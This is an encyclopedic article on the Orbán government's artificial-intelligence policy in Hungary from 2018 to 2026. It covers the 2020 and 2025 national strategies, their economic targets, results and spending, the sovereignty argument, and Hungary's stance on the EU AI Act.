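# The Orbán government's policy on artificial intelligence in Hungary, 2018 to 2026

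## The AI Coalition and the 2020 strategy

Hungary developed its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) under Viktor Orbán, its longest-serving prime minister, who held office from 1998 to 2002 and from 2010 until May 2026. From 2010 his party, Fidesz, governed with a small Christian democratic ally, KDNP. Together they won four elections in a row, each time with two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. In 2014 Orbán described Hungary under his rule as an "illiberal state", and since 2022 the European Parliament has regarded the country as an "electoral autocracy".

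Orbán's government adopted a national AI strategy in 2020 and a renewed one in 2025. It presented AI as a question of national sovereignty as well as economic competitiveness. The emphasis on sovereignty fits how politicians in Orbán's party, Fidesz, prefer to describe themselves, as patriots and sovereigntists. Observers often call the party national-populist, a label for parties that claim to defend the nation and its ordinary people against elites and supranational bodies.

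The Orbán government lost power in the election of 12 April 2026. Tisza, the centre-right party of the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz–KDNP fell from 135 to 52. Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May.

### The AI Coalition

Hungary had no AI strategy in 2018. In April of that year it signed a declaration on AI cooperation with 25 other European states, and the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI later urged every member state to adopt a strategy during 2019. *Hungary's newly formed AI Coalition places nation on fast track*, a November 2018 note from the law firm CMS, discussed Hungary's plans alongside the EU's search for a response to American and Chinese dominance in AI.

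The AI Coalition, a forum of companies, universities and public bodies that was to help write the Hungarian strategy, was founded on 9 October 2018 at a conference in Balatonfüred. The American Chamber of Commerce in Hungary, which signed the founding document, reported that the invitation had come from László Palkovics, the minister for innovation and technology, and Roland Jakab, the coalition's leader. Telenor Hungary, a mobile operator that also signed, credited the ministry with the initiative. The research institute SZTAKI put the number of founders at about 70, and the non-profit company Neumann Nonprofit Kft. put it at 78.

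By July 2019 the AI Coalition had more than 180 member organisations and 660 experts in six working groups, according to its slides, *Artificial Intelligence Coalition* (2019). Managers from IBM and Vodafone jointly led the largest group, on applications and market development, and a manager from T-Systems led the one on technology and security. People from universities and from SZTAKI led the other four, on data, international relations, education, and regulation and ethics. The board had eight seats, including one each for multinationals (held by Jakab), start-ups, small firms, the chambers of commerce and academia. Trade unions had no seat, although the 2020 strategy addressed jobs.

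The same slides list four objectives for the AI Coalition: to bring Hungary to the European forefront in AI, make domestic companies more competitive, involve start-ups and small firms in development projects, and persuade the government to use AI and open up its data. Sovereignty is not among them, though Jakab gave it more weight later. According to the Hungarian National Assembly's *Jegyzőkönyv* (2024), the minutes of a subcommittee meeting, he told members of parliament that the founders had also wanted Hungary to have a position on "digital self-determination". They may have, but the papers from the first year are about competitiveness.

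Drafting took about a year and a half. In February 2019, small project teams started work, each with two to four months to produce material for the strategy, and Hungary's ICT association compared the strategies of 15 countries and the EU. The Hungarian government's *AI action plan and strategy to be developed this year* (2019) records that Palkovics told the coalition's members in June that their proposals would first become an action plan and then the basis of the strategy. Work on the tasks that did not need a government decision began that autumn. The finished strategy, the Hungarian government's *Magyarország Mesterséges Intelligencia Stratégiája 2020-2030* (2020), is dated May 2020. In his foreword, Palkovics called it the joint work of more than 240 organisations and 1,000 experts. He and Jakab presented it at the University of Debrecen in September.

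According to *Supporting the creation of an AI Innovation Hub and AI Strategy*, a case study the consultancy PwC wrote for prospective clients, the firm managed the expert groups, helped to write and synthesise the strategy, and supported the work on its budget and performance indicators. The strategy's estimates for GDP growth and jobs in Hungary also came from PwC.

### Pillars, sectors and programmes

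The strategy sets goals for 2030 and lists measures up to 2025, in three layers.

The strategy's bottom layer consists of six foundation pillars. Three cover the stages from data to use: a data economy, research and development, and the uptake of applications. The other three support these with skills, computing infrastructure, and legal and ethical rules. Most of the new institutions belong to this layer. A National Data Asset Agency was to help public bodies release their data for reuse, a national AI laboratory was to coordinate research, and an innovation centre was to help companies, especially small ones, try AI. The government also planned a supercomputer of five petaflops (five quadrillion operations a second) for 2022, and an "AI Challenge" that would introduce a million people to AI and give 100,000 of them a basic course by the end of 2021.

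The strategy's middle layer covers individual sectors: manufacturing, health care, agriculture, public administration, energy, logistics and transport. The strategy aimed to build on what Hungary already had, such as well-integrated health records and a test track for self-driving cars at Zalaegerszeg. The public administration chapter is the broadest. It includes chatbots for government offices, automated official decisions, border-control systems, data-driven crime prevention and several military uses.

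The top layer of the strategy consists of seven "transformative programmes", long-term projects that citizens were supposed to notice in their own lives. CMS lists them in English as self-driving vehicles, health consciousness in a digital world, climate-driven agriculture, data wallets, AI-supported personal development, automated administration in Hungarian, and energy networks built around renewables. The data wallet, the most unusual idea, would let citizens see which organisations held what data about them, decide who else might use the data and for what purpose, and receive money or services in return.

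The government expected to spend HUF 170 billion on the strategy by 2030, in addition to any spending by companies, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Growth Curve Thru 2030 to be Defined by Newly Revealed AI Strategy*.

Chapter 3.2 contains the target indicators. Three are economic:

- AI should make GDP in 2030 15% higher than forecasts would otherwise have it.
- Productivity in Hungarian companies should rise by 26% on average compared with 2020.
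- One million people should have moved into work of higher added value, supported by AI.

The other goals concern citizens more directly. By 2030 two million people were to manage their data through a data wallet, 2.5 million were to have had AI-supported education, and three million were to receive AI-based health services. People were to handle 60% of administrative business electronically, without a clerk. Hungary was to be Europe's leading centre for developing and testing self-driving vehicles. The list also includes a 32% cut in ammonia emissions from farming, which Hungary was already aiming for under EU directives. Some of the strategy's goals are easier to check than others, since data wallets can be counted but nobody can observe how much of GDP is due to AI.

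### "A question of national sovereignty"

Chapter 1.5, which has this phrase as its title, fills less than a page. It warns that digital technology creates new means of attack and influence that can endanger the self-determination of individuals, communities and the state, and that AI increases this danger. It names three threats. AI gives attackers new methods in cyberspace, where the fight over data is already fierce. It allows more refined influence operations aimed directly at citizens. And because AI systems learn from data, losing control of data that is critical to society or the economy does more harm. The chapter does not attack Brussels or Silicon Valley, though a reader might expect it to, given who was in power.

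The strategy does not blame any particular country or company. Its remedies are modest: state bodies should coordinate their efforts, and the public should learn to use technology consciously. It aims to defend individual self-determination and protect personal freedoms "in line with European values", but does not discuss whether the state's own use of AI, for instance in the policing projects in the public administration chapter, might threaten that self-determination.

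Chapter 2.3 of the strategy lists Hungary's dependence on global providers and its lack of its own platform technology among the country's weaknesses. Hungarian also has relatively few speakers, so the world market has little reason to produce good Hungarian language technology, and the strategy warns that this could weaken the use of Hungarian in the digital age. It proposes public collections of written and spoken Hungarian for training language software, with the aim of making that software as good as software for the major languages. I find the language argument the most convincing part of the sovereignty case because it identifies a market failure that a government can do something about.

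The proposals also show that this idea of sovereignty was far from self-sufficiency. One goal of the programme for automated administration was to make Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana available in Hungarian, which would help the language without reducing dependence on American companies. The government also planned tax incentives to attract foreign research centres to Hungary.

The EU appears in the strategy mainly as a partner and a source of money. According to chapter 1.4, a comprehensive AI strategy is "practically a precondition" for winning support from centrally managed EU programmes in the 2021–2027 budget. The goals mention building "digital sovereignty" only in chapter 3.1, under the heading of global partnership, alongside a promise to take part in the EU's digital market and shape its rules according to European and, within them, Hungarian interests. There was still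 little to object to, since the European Commission had published a white paper on possible AI rules in February 2020 but had not yet proposed the AI Act.

### Where HUF 6,400 billion comes from

The strategy's economic case rests on one calculation, that AI would add about HUF 6,400 billion to Hungarian GDP in 2030 if it had the effect forecast for southern Europe.

The growth rates come from a model of the world economy described in PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). PwC's economists estimated how much AI would raise productivity and how much demand would grow as products became better and more personalised. They fed both estimates into the model and compared the result with a baseline that continued past trends. World GDP in 2030 was up to 14% higher than in the baseline, with large differences between regions.

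The 2020 strategy's estimates start from Hungary's share of world GDP in 2017 and apply the regional rates to it. The strategy does not state the Hungarian GDP it assumes for 2030, but every regional row of its table implies the same figure, about HUF 55,600 billion (for example, 6,399 / 0.115).

| Region whose rate Hungary would match | GDP gain in 2030 | Gain for Hungary (HUF billion) |
|---|---|---|
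| Latin America | 5.4% | 3,005 |
| Northern Europe | 9.9% | 5,508 |
| Southern Europe | 11.5% | 6,399 |
| North America | 14.5% | 8,068 |
| China | 26.1% | 14,523 |
| World average | 14% | 7,623 |

The strategy concludes from the differences between the rows that investment in AI adoption could be worth trillions of forints, but the figures do not support this. The executive summary calls the 11.5% an "adoption rate", but in PwC's model it is the size of the gain, which depends only partly on adoption. PwC attributed much of China's 26.1% to low initial productivity, which leaves more room to catch up, and to weaker competition, which means that new firms push prices down further. Adopting AI faster would not create these conditions in Hungary.

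The southern European row is more sensible, but it also depends on several assumptions. Hungary's share of the world economy has to stay at its 2017 level, and its economy, which relies heavily on manufacturing, has to respond to AI like the average of the region the drafters assigned it to. Everything else also has to go as expected, since PwC warned that trade policy, financial crises and other shocks could amplify or cancel the effect, so that it might never show in actual growth figures. In PwC's slow scenario, where the world takes ten years longer to reach the same level of adoption, the global gain in 2030 falls to 9.8%. Scaled down in the same proportion, the Hungarian gain would be roughly HUF 4,500 billion.

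The HUF 6,400 billion figure illustrates what a global model would mean for an economy of Hungary's size, and nobody had modelled Hungary itself. According to the Hungarian government's *Hungary would like to benefit from the opportunities afforded by artificial intelligence*, Palkovics said at the launch that AI could be responsible for 11 to 14% of the country's GDP by 2030, a range that matches the southern European and world rates.

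The official target was higher still, at 15%, or about HUF 8,300 billion. It exceeded even the rate for North America, which PwC attributed to that region's lead in AI and its readiness to adopt it. Chapter 3.2 does not calculate how Hungary would reach the target, which was simply meant to exceed both the regional and the global figure.

### 900,000 jobs, and only "narrow" AI

In *How will AI impact the Hungarian labour market?*, PwC's Hungarian office estimated that automation would affect more than 900,000 jobs in Hungary, about a quarter of the total, by the mid-2030s. It expected three waves, with software first taking over simple calculation and data analysis, mostly in finance and IT, then clerical work in the second half of the 2020s, and manual work and driving in the 2030s. The last wave would hit Hungary hardest because it is an industrial country. Manufacturing accounts for 384,500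 of the affected jobs, followed by transport with 107,900 and construction with 106,600.

The affected jobs would not necessarily be lost. PwC based the estimate mainly on what would be technically feasible, said that cost, law and politics might keep the real extent lower, and expected new jobs to broadly make up for those that disappeared. The OECD skills survey behind the method did not yet cover Hungary, so the analysts used data from Slovakia, Slovenia, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania instead. These choices are reasonable, but they make a figure like 384,500 somewhat less precise than it looks.

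The government rounded up the estimate of 900,000 workers affected by AI and set a target of moving a million people into better work by 2030, although PwC expected the largest wave of change only after that date. Retraining people before their jobs change is a good idea in principle, but it is harder to see how a million people, in a labour force of little more than four million, would already be in new AI-supported work before most of the change had arrived.

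The strategy covers only "narrow" AI, which a footnote in the first chapter defines as systems that can reproduce only particular areas of human intelligence. It excludes "general" AI, which could reproduce all of human intelligence, on the grounds that research on it was too undeveloped and uncertain. That was a common judgement in 2020, and the strategy, which describes itself as a living document, left room to revise it by requiring a review at least every two years. According to the minutes of the Hungarian National Assembly, Jakab told the subcommittee in April 2024 that generative AI had been little known when the strategy was written, and that the events of late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot, called for immediate action. The renewed strategy was still in preparation at the time.

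## Results of the strategy and its renewal in 2025

Most of the goals in the 2020 strategy had deadlines, so their outcomes can be checked. *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, by the student András Ferenczy (2025), is the most detailed check. Ferenczy searched public records for what had become of 22 of the strategy's 71 goals by February 2025. He chose at least one goal from each category and preferred those that were specific and measurable, so the other 49 are probably harder to trace. He also spoke to Roland Jakab, who led the AI Coalition, and Tibor Gulyás, a former deputy state secretary in the ministry that wrote the strategy.

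Ferenczy studied at Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a Budapest college with close ties to Fidesz. In 2020 Orbán's government gave the foundation behind it 10% stakes in the oil company MOL and the drug maker Gedeon Richter, and Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director (no relation), chaired its board. Despite these ties, the study mostly does not favor the government. Ferenczy suspected that Hungary had pursued the strategy mainly to meet EU expectations, though Gulyás told him that the idea had come from within Hungary. A more serious limitation is that Ferenczy could search only public information, and a project without a website may still exist.

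### What the government delivered

The clearest success is Komondor, the five-petaflop supercomputer in Debrecen. It began operating at the end of 2022, about nine months late, and cost nearly HUF 7 billion. The state also did well with open data. The target was 100 public datasets by January 2022, and Ferenczy counted 2,283 three years later.

The MIA chatbot has answered questions on the website of the government's telephone hotline since May 2021. It suggests replies to citizens and to call-centre staff, and learns from the replies that staff confirm. In 2022 it resolved 38% of that year's inquiries without human help, and by early 2025 it had handled nearly a million inquiries in total.

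The data wallet, which the government launched in September 2024, had more mixed results. Jakab counted it as a significant achievement and a first for the region, but companies had not yet connected their services to it, so people could do little with it. By then the government had also made the project part of its digital citizenship programme, which was meant to provide the electronic identity wallet required by EU law. The 2020 idea that citizens might earn money from their data had largely turned into a way of complying with that law.

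Several other goals produced little or no visible result. Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) set up a centre for AI regulation and ethics, but Ferenczy found no website or publication from it. He also found no AI research cluster for public administration and no rating system for health apps. Pupils got a questionnaire that matches them to careers by fixed rules instead of the planned AI career adviser. The government had also promised to equip the main national roads with "self-driving" infrastructure by 2025, but did not define the term. Ferenczy contradicts himself about the 400 self-service kiosks planned for government offices, writing in one place that he could not confirm their installation and in another that they are in use.

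Ferenczy also could not establish whether 100,000 people had completed the AI Challenge, the public course on the basics of AI. He found that a gambling company had taken over the campaign's lapsed web address and kept the old design and logos to promote its services. The goal had probably been met, however, since the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than 120,000 people had passed the first test module. The government evidently documented even its successes poorly, and some of the other results Ferenczy could not establish may be missing for equally harmless reasons.

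By February 2025 the government had published none of the reviews that the strategy required every two years. This mattered because most of the strategy's deadlines had passed by the end of 2022, and it gave ministries few new tasks after that. Gulyás said that officials had reviewed the strategy thoroughly and measured its effects. If so, they did not publish the results, and the OECD's database entry, *Hungary's AI Strategy*, records no evaluation.

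### Counting the money

Ferenczy puts public investment in the goals he examined at HUF 1,896 billion, or about EUR 4.65 billion. That is eleven times the HUF 170 billion the government had expected to spend on the whole strategy by 2030, because almost all of it was spending on things other than AI.

| Item | HUF billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Smart electricity grids | 1,051 | 55.4% |
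| Digital identity, including the data wallet | 733 | 38.7% |
| Health IT | 65 | 3.4% |
| Supercomputers | 14 | 0.7% |
| National AI laboratory | 9 | 0.5% |
| Autonomous-vehicle laboratory | 6 | 0.3% |
| AI accelerator centres | 1 | 0.1% |
| Other goals with known funding | 17 | 0.9% |

Grids, digital identity and health IT make up 98% of the total. The two laboratories, the accelerator centres and the supercomputers come to HUF 30 billion, or 1.6%.

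The grid figure is the weakest. It includes HUF 570 billion of investment announced by the Hungarian arm of E.ON, a German energy company, and this is not public money. It also includes a HUF 50 billion loan from the European Investment Bank to the state energy company. Ferenczy lists a budget of HUF 120 billion for a cross-border grid project with Slovakia and an EU grant of HUF 41 billion towards it. He seems to have counted the grant twice, because his total of HUF 1,051 billion matches the sum of his items only if both are included.

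The digital identity figure is almost entirely the budget of a programme to modernise electronic public administration until 2029, and the EU pays 80% of it. The data wallet's own project received HUF 1 billion. Even the HUF 30 billion figure is too high, because 7 billion of it is EU funding for Levente, a second supercomputer that Hungary had not yet bought. The largest item in the last row of the table is an irrigation project at a state stud farm, which was supposed to become a test site for farming technology.

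However, Ferenczy found no separate figures for half of the goals, including the MIA chatbot. According to the OECD, this is because the strategy had no budget of its own and drew on Hungarian and EU money from each sector's programmes. HUF 30 billion is therefore probably too low, but it is a much better guide to the scale of Hungary's AI spending than HUF 1,896 billion.

### The break of 2022

Until late 2022, one ministry, under László Palkovics, wrote the strategy and carried it out. Gulyás considered this a strength because the same people made the decisions, controlled the money and had the expertise. He told Ferenczy that even the pandemic had helped on balance, because it pushed companies and public offices to digitalise.

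Then Russia invaded Ukraine, energy prices rose sharply and securing supplies became the government's main concern. Palkovics resigned near the end of the year. The government abolished his ministry, created a Ministry of Energy and divided the AI tasks among several departments. By 2024, according to the OECD, two ministries and the prime minister's cabinet office shared responsibility for AI, and the working group that coordinated them was under the tax authority.

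According to the minutes of the Hungarian National Assembly, Palkovics later told members of parliament that Hungary had paid somewhat less attention to AI from 2022, and that the rest of the world had too. His claim about the rest of the world is hard to accept, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments and companies elsewhere rushed to respond just as Hungary was splitting up the ministry in charge.

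The two insiders disagree about the effect of dividing the tasks. Jakab said that implementation had become fragmented because no body had both a clear mandate and the authority to oversee the work across ministries. Gulyás denied that the division had halted or weakened implementation.

Neither man was a neutral observer. Jakab's coalition had helped to write the strategy but had no power to carry it out. By 2026 he was also chief executive of the Hungarian Research Network, whose institutes do much of the country's AI research (Benczúr, Jakab and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-driven research for society and the economy*). Gulyás had stayed on as a deputy state secretary after the break, so criticism of this period was partly criticism of his own work. Jakab's account is still the more convincing. If having everything in one ministry helped, as Gulyás believed, then losing that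 arrangement should have done some harm. Gulyás also said that AI had come to need one official with the power to move things forward, which is close to what Jakab had found missing.

### A commissioner and a new strategy

That official was Palkovics, whom the government brought back in February 2025 as government commissioner for AI, with Gulyás as his chief strategic adviser. Gulyás described the post as attached to the Prime Minister's Office, which put Palkovics directly under Orbán instead of a minister. He was to coordinate the ministries, each of which would have its own AI officer. His own office was small, and the parliamentary minutes list a lawyer from it as an employee of the Ministry of Energy.

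The government published the renewed strategy on 3 September 2025. It has six pillars, which CMS lists as regulation and security, infrastructure, education, the data economy, research, and the uptake of applications. Apart from security, which is new, these are much the same as the 2020 pillars. Three focus areas (AI for society, for technology and for business) replace the older layers of sectors and programmes. The government promised to review the strategy every year, which was sensible given how fast AI was changing, but it had not kept its earlier promise of a review every two years.

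It also kept the main economic targets for 2030, including the 15% gain in GDP. Half of the decade had passed, and Hungarian companies were slow to adopt AI. The share using it doubled between 2023 and 2024, but only to 7.4%. The EU average was 13.5%, according to slides by the economy minister, Márton Nagy (2025), in *Európai kihívások, magyar lehetőségek az AI-korszak hajnalán*. Palkovics blamed the gap on the large number of small firms, saying that big companies in Hungary used AI about as much as those elsewhere in Europe, but Nagy's slides show low use among large companies too.

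Nagy also announced two venture capital programmes, worth about HUF 17 billion and HUF 51.5 billion, with AI start-ups as a priority. Together they are worth more than twice the AI-specific spending Ferenczy could find, although other technologies were also eligible.

The commissioner changed his position on AI education within months. The magazine Hungarian Conservative quoted him as saying in 2025 that it "must begin as early as kindergarten". In October he told members of parliament that starting in kindergarten would have been a bad idea and that nobody had proposed it, but later in the same meeting he conceded that a discussion paper had raised the possibility. The government instead started a pilot in 60 vocational schools, with ten hours of lessons on AI per half-year, and a free three-hour course for adults, which about 40,000 people were taking by October.

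In mid-October 2025 the government issued its first three decisions to implement the strategy, and Palkovics said more than twenty others would follow. They concerned a database of Hungarian language and culture with an AI model built on it, large data centres, and the country's next step in technology, by which Palkovics meant mainly autonomous machines and humanoid robots. He expected the car industry to build the robots because it already makes the sensors, motors and batteries they need.

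The cultural database was the most distinctive of these plans. The national archives hold 300 kilometres of documents, and Palkovics wanted to use them for more than language. According to the minutes of the Hungarian National Assembly, his example was the battle of Mohács in 1526, after which the Ottomans occupied much of Hungary. He suggested that an AI system could learn how the arrival of a people with another religion had changed the economy, society and art, and then predict how Muslim immigration would affect European societies today. He thought the same method might work for the Mongol invasion, or for comparing the EU with Austria-Hungary.

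Digitising the archives is worthwhile, but the forecasting idea is weak. A model needs many cases to learn a pattern, and Hungary has been conquered only a handful of times, with many other causes at work each time. A 16th-century military occupation is also a poor guide to the migration of workers or refugees who live under the host country's laws. The example does show how easily the government could bring one of its favourite political themes into its AI plans.

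### Levente and the Hungarian language models

In June 2022 the government announced Levente, a planned 20-petaflop supercomputer that would be four times as powerful as Komondor. The OECD put the cost at HUF 17.38 billion and attributed the project's delay to the pandemic and geopolitical troubles, but its reference for the project leads to a similarly named German machine, Levante. In October 2025 Palkovics said the purchasing procedure would begin soon and he hoped to have the computer running around the end of 2026, more than four years after its announcement. It is unclear whether the government signed a contract before it left office in May 2026.

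Hungary got access to a far larger computer much sooner. In October 2025 it won EU support for a link to JUPITER, a machine in Jülich, Germany, that reaches about 1,000 petaflops. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide last updated that May, reports that the arrangement comes with about EUR 10 million in funding for Hungarian researchers, companies and public bodies. Hungarian users have to share JUPITER with the rest of Europe, but it is about 200 times as powerful as Komondor. Access to it probably did more for demanding research in Hungary than Levente would have.

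Palkovics said that projects to bring large data centres to Hungary were under way, without naming any. He argued that the country's energy mix suited them. Nagy's slides, from seven weeks earlier, list expensive energy among the reasons Europe was falling behind in AI, with industrial electricity at more than twice the American or Chinese price.

Before the renewal, the Hungarian Research Centre for Linguistics had already released a family of Hungarian language models called PULI, one of them based on Llama 2 from the American company Meta. OTP, the country's largest bank, had its own supercomputer for training such models. The renewed strategy calls for fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on selected data, in this case Hungarian texts. This costs far less than building a model from scratch. Palkovics accepted that Hungarian models could not match the global ones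 and saw their value in specialised tasks, for which the state had well-organised data on areas such as farming, forestry and health, as The Budapest Times' *Government Commissioner Palkovics* reports.

The large cultural model was still a plan when the government lost power. Benczúr and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe the move of Hungarian language research towards generative AI as still to come, and Tisza promised voters a full Hungarian-language model in the April election. The Orbán government did complete a smaller project in March 2026, when the Ministry of Justice opened a website where anyone can ask questions about Hungarian law in ordinary language and get answers drawn from official sources. Progress elsewhere was uneven, and Chambers describes the central bank as an exception among public bodies because it acted quickly.

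### Sovereignty on foreign hardware

In 2020 the strategy's chapter on sovereignty dealt mainly with cyberattacks, influence operations and the loss of data. Five years later, in its statement on the renewed strategy in Trade Magazin's *Hungary’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2025-2030) published*, the ministry called digital and data sovereignty "of paramount importance", citing the mass of false data produced by AI. The AI Council (Magyar Mesterséges Intelligencia Tanács, 2025), an advisory body under Palkovics, set out a broader practical programme in the declaration from its first meeting in December. It wanted Hungarian language models, more computing capacity in the country and a "sovereign" government cloud where central state bodies could keep their data and run their software. It also committed itself to a much harder goal, the independence of basic AI technologies.

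Hungary depended on American companies at almost every level of that technology. Komondor is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips. By Nagy's figures, three American companies held 70% of the European cloud market in 2024, and European providers held about 15%. Many of the AI tools sold to Hungarian lawyers run on OpenAI's ChatGPT. The state also paid half the cost of a HUF 1.5 billion project in which the University of Debrecen and the American company GE HealthCare built software to search Hungarian medical notes and scans.

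Chinese companies mattered more as investors in industry. The battery maker CATL chose Debrecen for a large factory and the car maker BYD chose Szeged, and Palkovics defended batteries in parliament as an innovative product that a high-tech economy could build on. Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary’s Path to AI Sovereignty*, an essay from early 2026 that is broadly sympathetic to the government's aims, warns that Hungary's dependence on Chinese investment could conflict with its dependence on advanced chips, which come almost entirely from the United States and its allies. Washington might hesitate to supply a country so close to China for fear that the chips would end up there. The essay recommends that Hungary use its diplomatic influence to secure access to computing power, and that it fine-tune open models from companies such as Meta or the French firm Mistral.

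The sovereignty programme still had some value. If a government runs a fine-tuned open model on its own servers, a foreign supplier cannot read the data or switch the model off, even though foreigners designed the chips and trained the original model. A state cloud offers similar protection if the state controls the software as well as the building. The government could realistically gain control over particular uses of AI, such as processing medical records or tax files. A country of 9.5 million people could not have become independent in the basic technologies, even with a much larger budget than the one Ferenczy uncovered.

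### Self-aware AI

The government said much less about what advanced AI systems might do on their own. The AI Council listed preserving human oversight and control among the ethical questions it wanted to keep examining. According to the Sándor Palace's *Artificial intelligence can never replace human intellect* (2025), President Tamás Sulyok said that the effects of AI applications were unpredictable for the time being, but he was speaking as head of state, not for the government.

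Palkovics said on a podcast hosted by Zoltán Kovács, a state secretary, that he thought it unlikely that AI in its current form would become self-aware, because somebody would have to set out to make it so. "Why would humanity want to create an enemy?" he asked, according to The Budapest Times, adding that it already had enough of them. He found such fears interesting, but better discussed with philosophers or theologians than with mathematicians or engineers.

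He may well be right about consciousness, but the argument does not address the more common worry that training could give a capable system goals its developers neither intended nor noticed, even if nobody wants an enemy. Many researchers who fear advanced AI, a good number of them mathematicians and engineers, have this worry without expecting AI to become conscious or hate anyone. Palkovics came closer to this concern in parliament in October 2025, when he described a household robot that keeps learning after it is sold and changes its behaviour accordingly. He said Hungary was not prepared for such a product and thought one might be on sale within a year.

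## Hungary and the EU AI Act

Hungary did not write most of its own rules for products like that robot. They come from the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The Act distinguishes four levels of risk:

- Systems with an unacceptable risk are illegal, for example those that manipulate people without their knowledge or give citizens a social score.
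- High-risk systems, such as biometric identification or decision support in hospitals, have to pass a conformity assessment (a check against technical and other requirements), and a human must be able to oversee them.
- Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.
- Systems with minimal risk face almost no new duties.

The bans took effect in February 2025, and most of the other rules were due to follow in August 2026. The European Commission supervises the companies that develop large general-purpose models. For most other systems, each member state had to appoint two kinds of authority by August 2025. A notifying authority approves the organisations that carry out conformity assessments, and a market-surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market and can fine companies that break the rules.

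### What Hungary asked for

Hungary asked for stricter rules on several points during the AI Act negotiations, although Orbán's economy minister later complained about over-regulation. Some of these requests appear in *HU comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), a working paper of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws.

Hungary wanted all uses of emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from faces or voices, to count as high-risk. The draft classed it as high-risk only in policing, migration and border control. Hungary called the technology "highly intrusive" and warned that it could involve the mass collection of sensitive data.

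Hungary also proposed banning real-time biometric identification for everyone except law enforcement. This technology matches people in public places against a database as they pass, usually by their faces. The proposal would have restricted shops and other private users more than the draft did, but Hungary's comment did not ask for tighter limits on the police.

| Hungary's request in October 2022 | The AI Act as adopted |
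|---|---|
| Emotion recognition is high-risk in every setting | High-risk in general, and mostly banned at work and in schools |
| Nobody except law enforcement may use real-time biometric identification in public | The ban covers only law enforcement, with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk systems must log the data that goes in as well as the results | Required only for remote biometric identification, and only for searches that led to a match |
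| People who use AI privately, such as face recognition on a phone, are exempt | Exempt |

Only the last request would have loosened the rules. The European Parliament also pushed for tougher rules on emotion recognition, so Hungary can't take much of the credit for that result.

Fidesz politicians seemed comfortable with the law at the time. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that was much stricter on biometric identification than the final Act. Daily News Hungary's *Fidesz MEPs welcome EP position on regulation of AI transparency* quotes the MEP Edina Tóth as saying that "we support innovation but we must also consider the dangers". When the negotiations ended in early 2024, the state secretary Gergely Fábián said that Hungary had consistently argued for less red tape and more flexibility for member states, and that it was striving for a leading role, according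 to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary at the Forefront of Embracing the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

Ministers adopted the Act on 21 May 2024 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2024). The vote was unanimous (Agence Europe, *EU Council officially adopts AI Act*, 2024), so Hungary voted in favour. It did oppose other legislation, voting against a directive on the electricity market that governments adopted at the same time (Council of the EU, minutes, 2024).

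### The presidency and the Budapest Declaration

Hungary chaired the Council of the EU from July to December 2024, after the AI Act was finished. Its main contribution on AI concerned copyright, which the Act had largely left aside. In July it sent the other governments a questionnaire on generative AI and copyright, and in December it published a summary of their answers, which COMMUNIA's *Findings from the Hungarian Council presidency’s questionnaire on copyright and AI* discusses.

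In April 2025 a court near Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice to rule in a dispute between a Hungarian company and Google about AI output and copyright. According to Chambers, this appears to be the first time a national court has referred questions about AI and copyright to the EU court.

The presidency's best-known result was the Budapest Declaration on competitiveness, which EU leaders adopted on 8 November 2024. It followed a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. The leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in EU rules and asked the Commission to propose cutting companies' reporting duties by at least a quarter. Hungary's later complaint that Europe had too many rules was therefore one that all 27 governments already shared by the end of 2024.

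### What Orbán and his officials said about Brussels

Orbán himself said little about AI. His yearly speech to a summer camp in Romania in July 2025, published as *Lecture of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán* (2025), was mostly about war, the EU budget and migration. He mentioned AI in one passage, while listing conditions for keeping Hungary out of a war, one of which was self-sufficiency in arms, energy, food and digital capabilities. He said that AI was changing work, health care and the military, and that Hungary had to develop it nationally because "in this competition the European Union is worthless".

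He did not mention the AI Act, but he complained that Hungary would make no progress by waiting for the EU. He wanted Hungary to enter the race independently and work with other countries in the region. He also called for a "national algorithm", by which he meant organising his supporters online. His claim about the EU was undercut three months later, when Hungary won EU support for its link to the JUPITER supercomputer.

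The criticism of regulation came from Márton Nagy, the economy minister, who told an AI conference on 8 September 2025 that the EU was leading in AI regulation but falling behind in the race. In his slides, he listed over-regulation first among the obstacles to AI in Europe and argued that overlaps and inconsistencies between the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, create uncertainty that endangers innovation and burdens developers. He took much of this from Draghi, including a count of about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators.

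According to the minutes of the National Assembly, AI commissioner László Palkovics told a subcommittee on consumer protection on 28 October 2025 that nothing in the law prevented companies from bringing any AI system to the European market unless it fell into the banned category. He said that if anything held them back, it was access to information or finance, and "by no means the legal situation". He pointed out that cars also have to pass conformity assessments and that the car industry copes with them.

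Palkovics and Nagy disagreed about what mattered most, though their claims did not quite contradict each other, since a law can be a burden without keeping products off the market. Palkovics had the better argument. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in the autumn of 2025, so they can hardly have caused a gap that had opened years earlier. Nagy's other slides also support Palkovics, because they list weak financing, expensive energy and the loss of researchers to better-paid jobs in America. Nagy's point about uncertainty still has some force, because companies may delay investments when they do not know how regulators will interpret a new law.

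### Competing through quick approvals

Palkovics wanted Hungary to gain an advantage from the way it applied the AI Act. A company can have a high-risk system assessed in one member state and then sell it in all of them, so it can choose a country whose authorities are quick and clear. He gave the example of Lithuania, which has hardly any car industry, but where foreign manufacturers like to get their vehicles approved because the authority is flexible. He said companies would take their products elsewhere if Hungary's two AI authorities worked badly.

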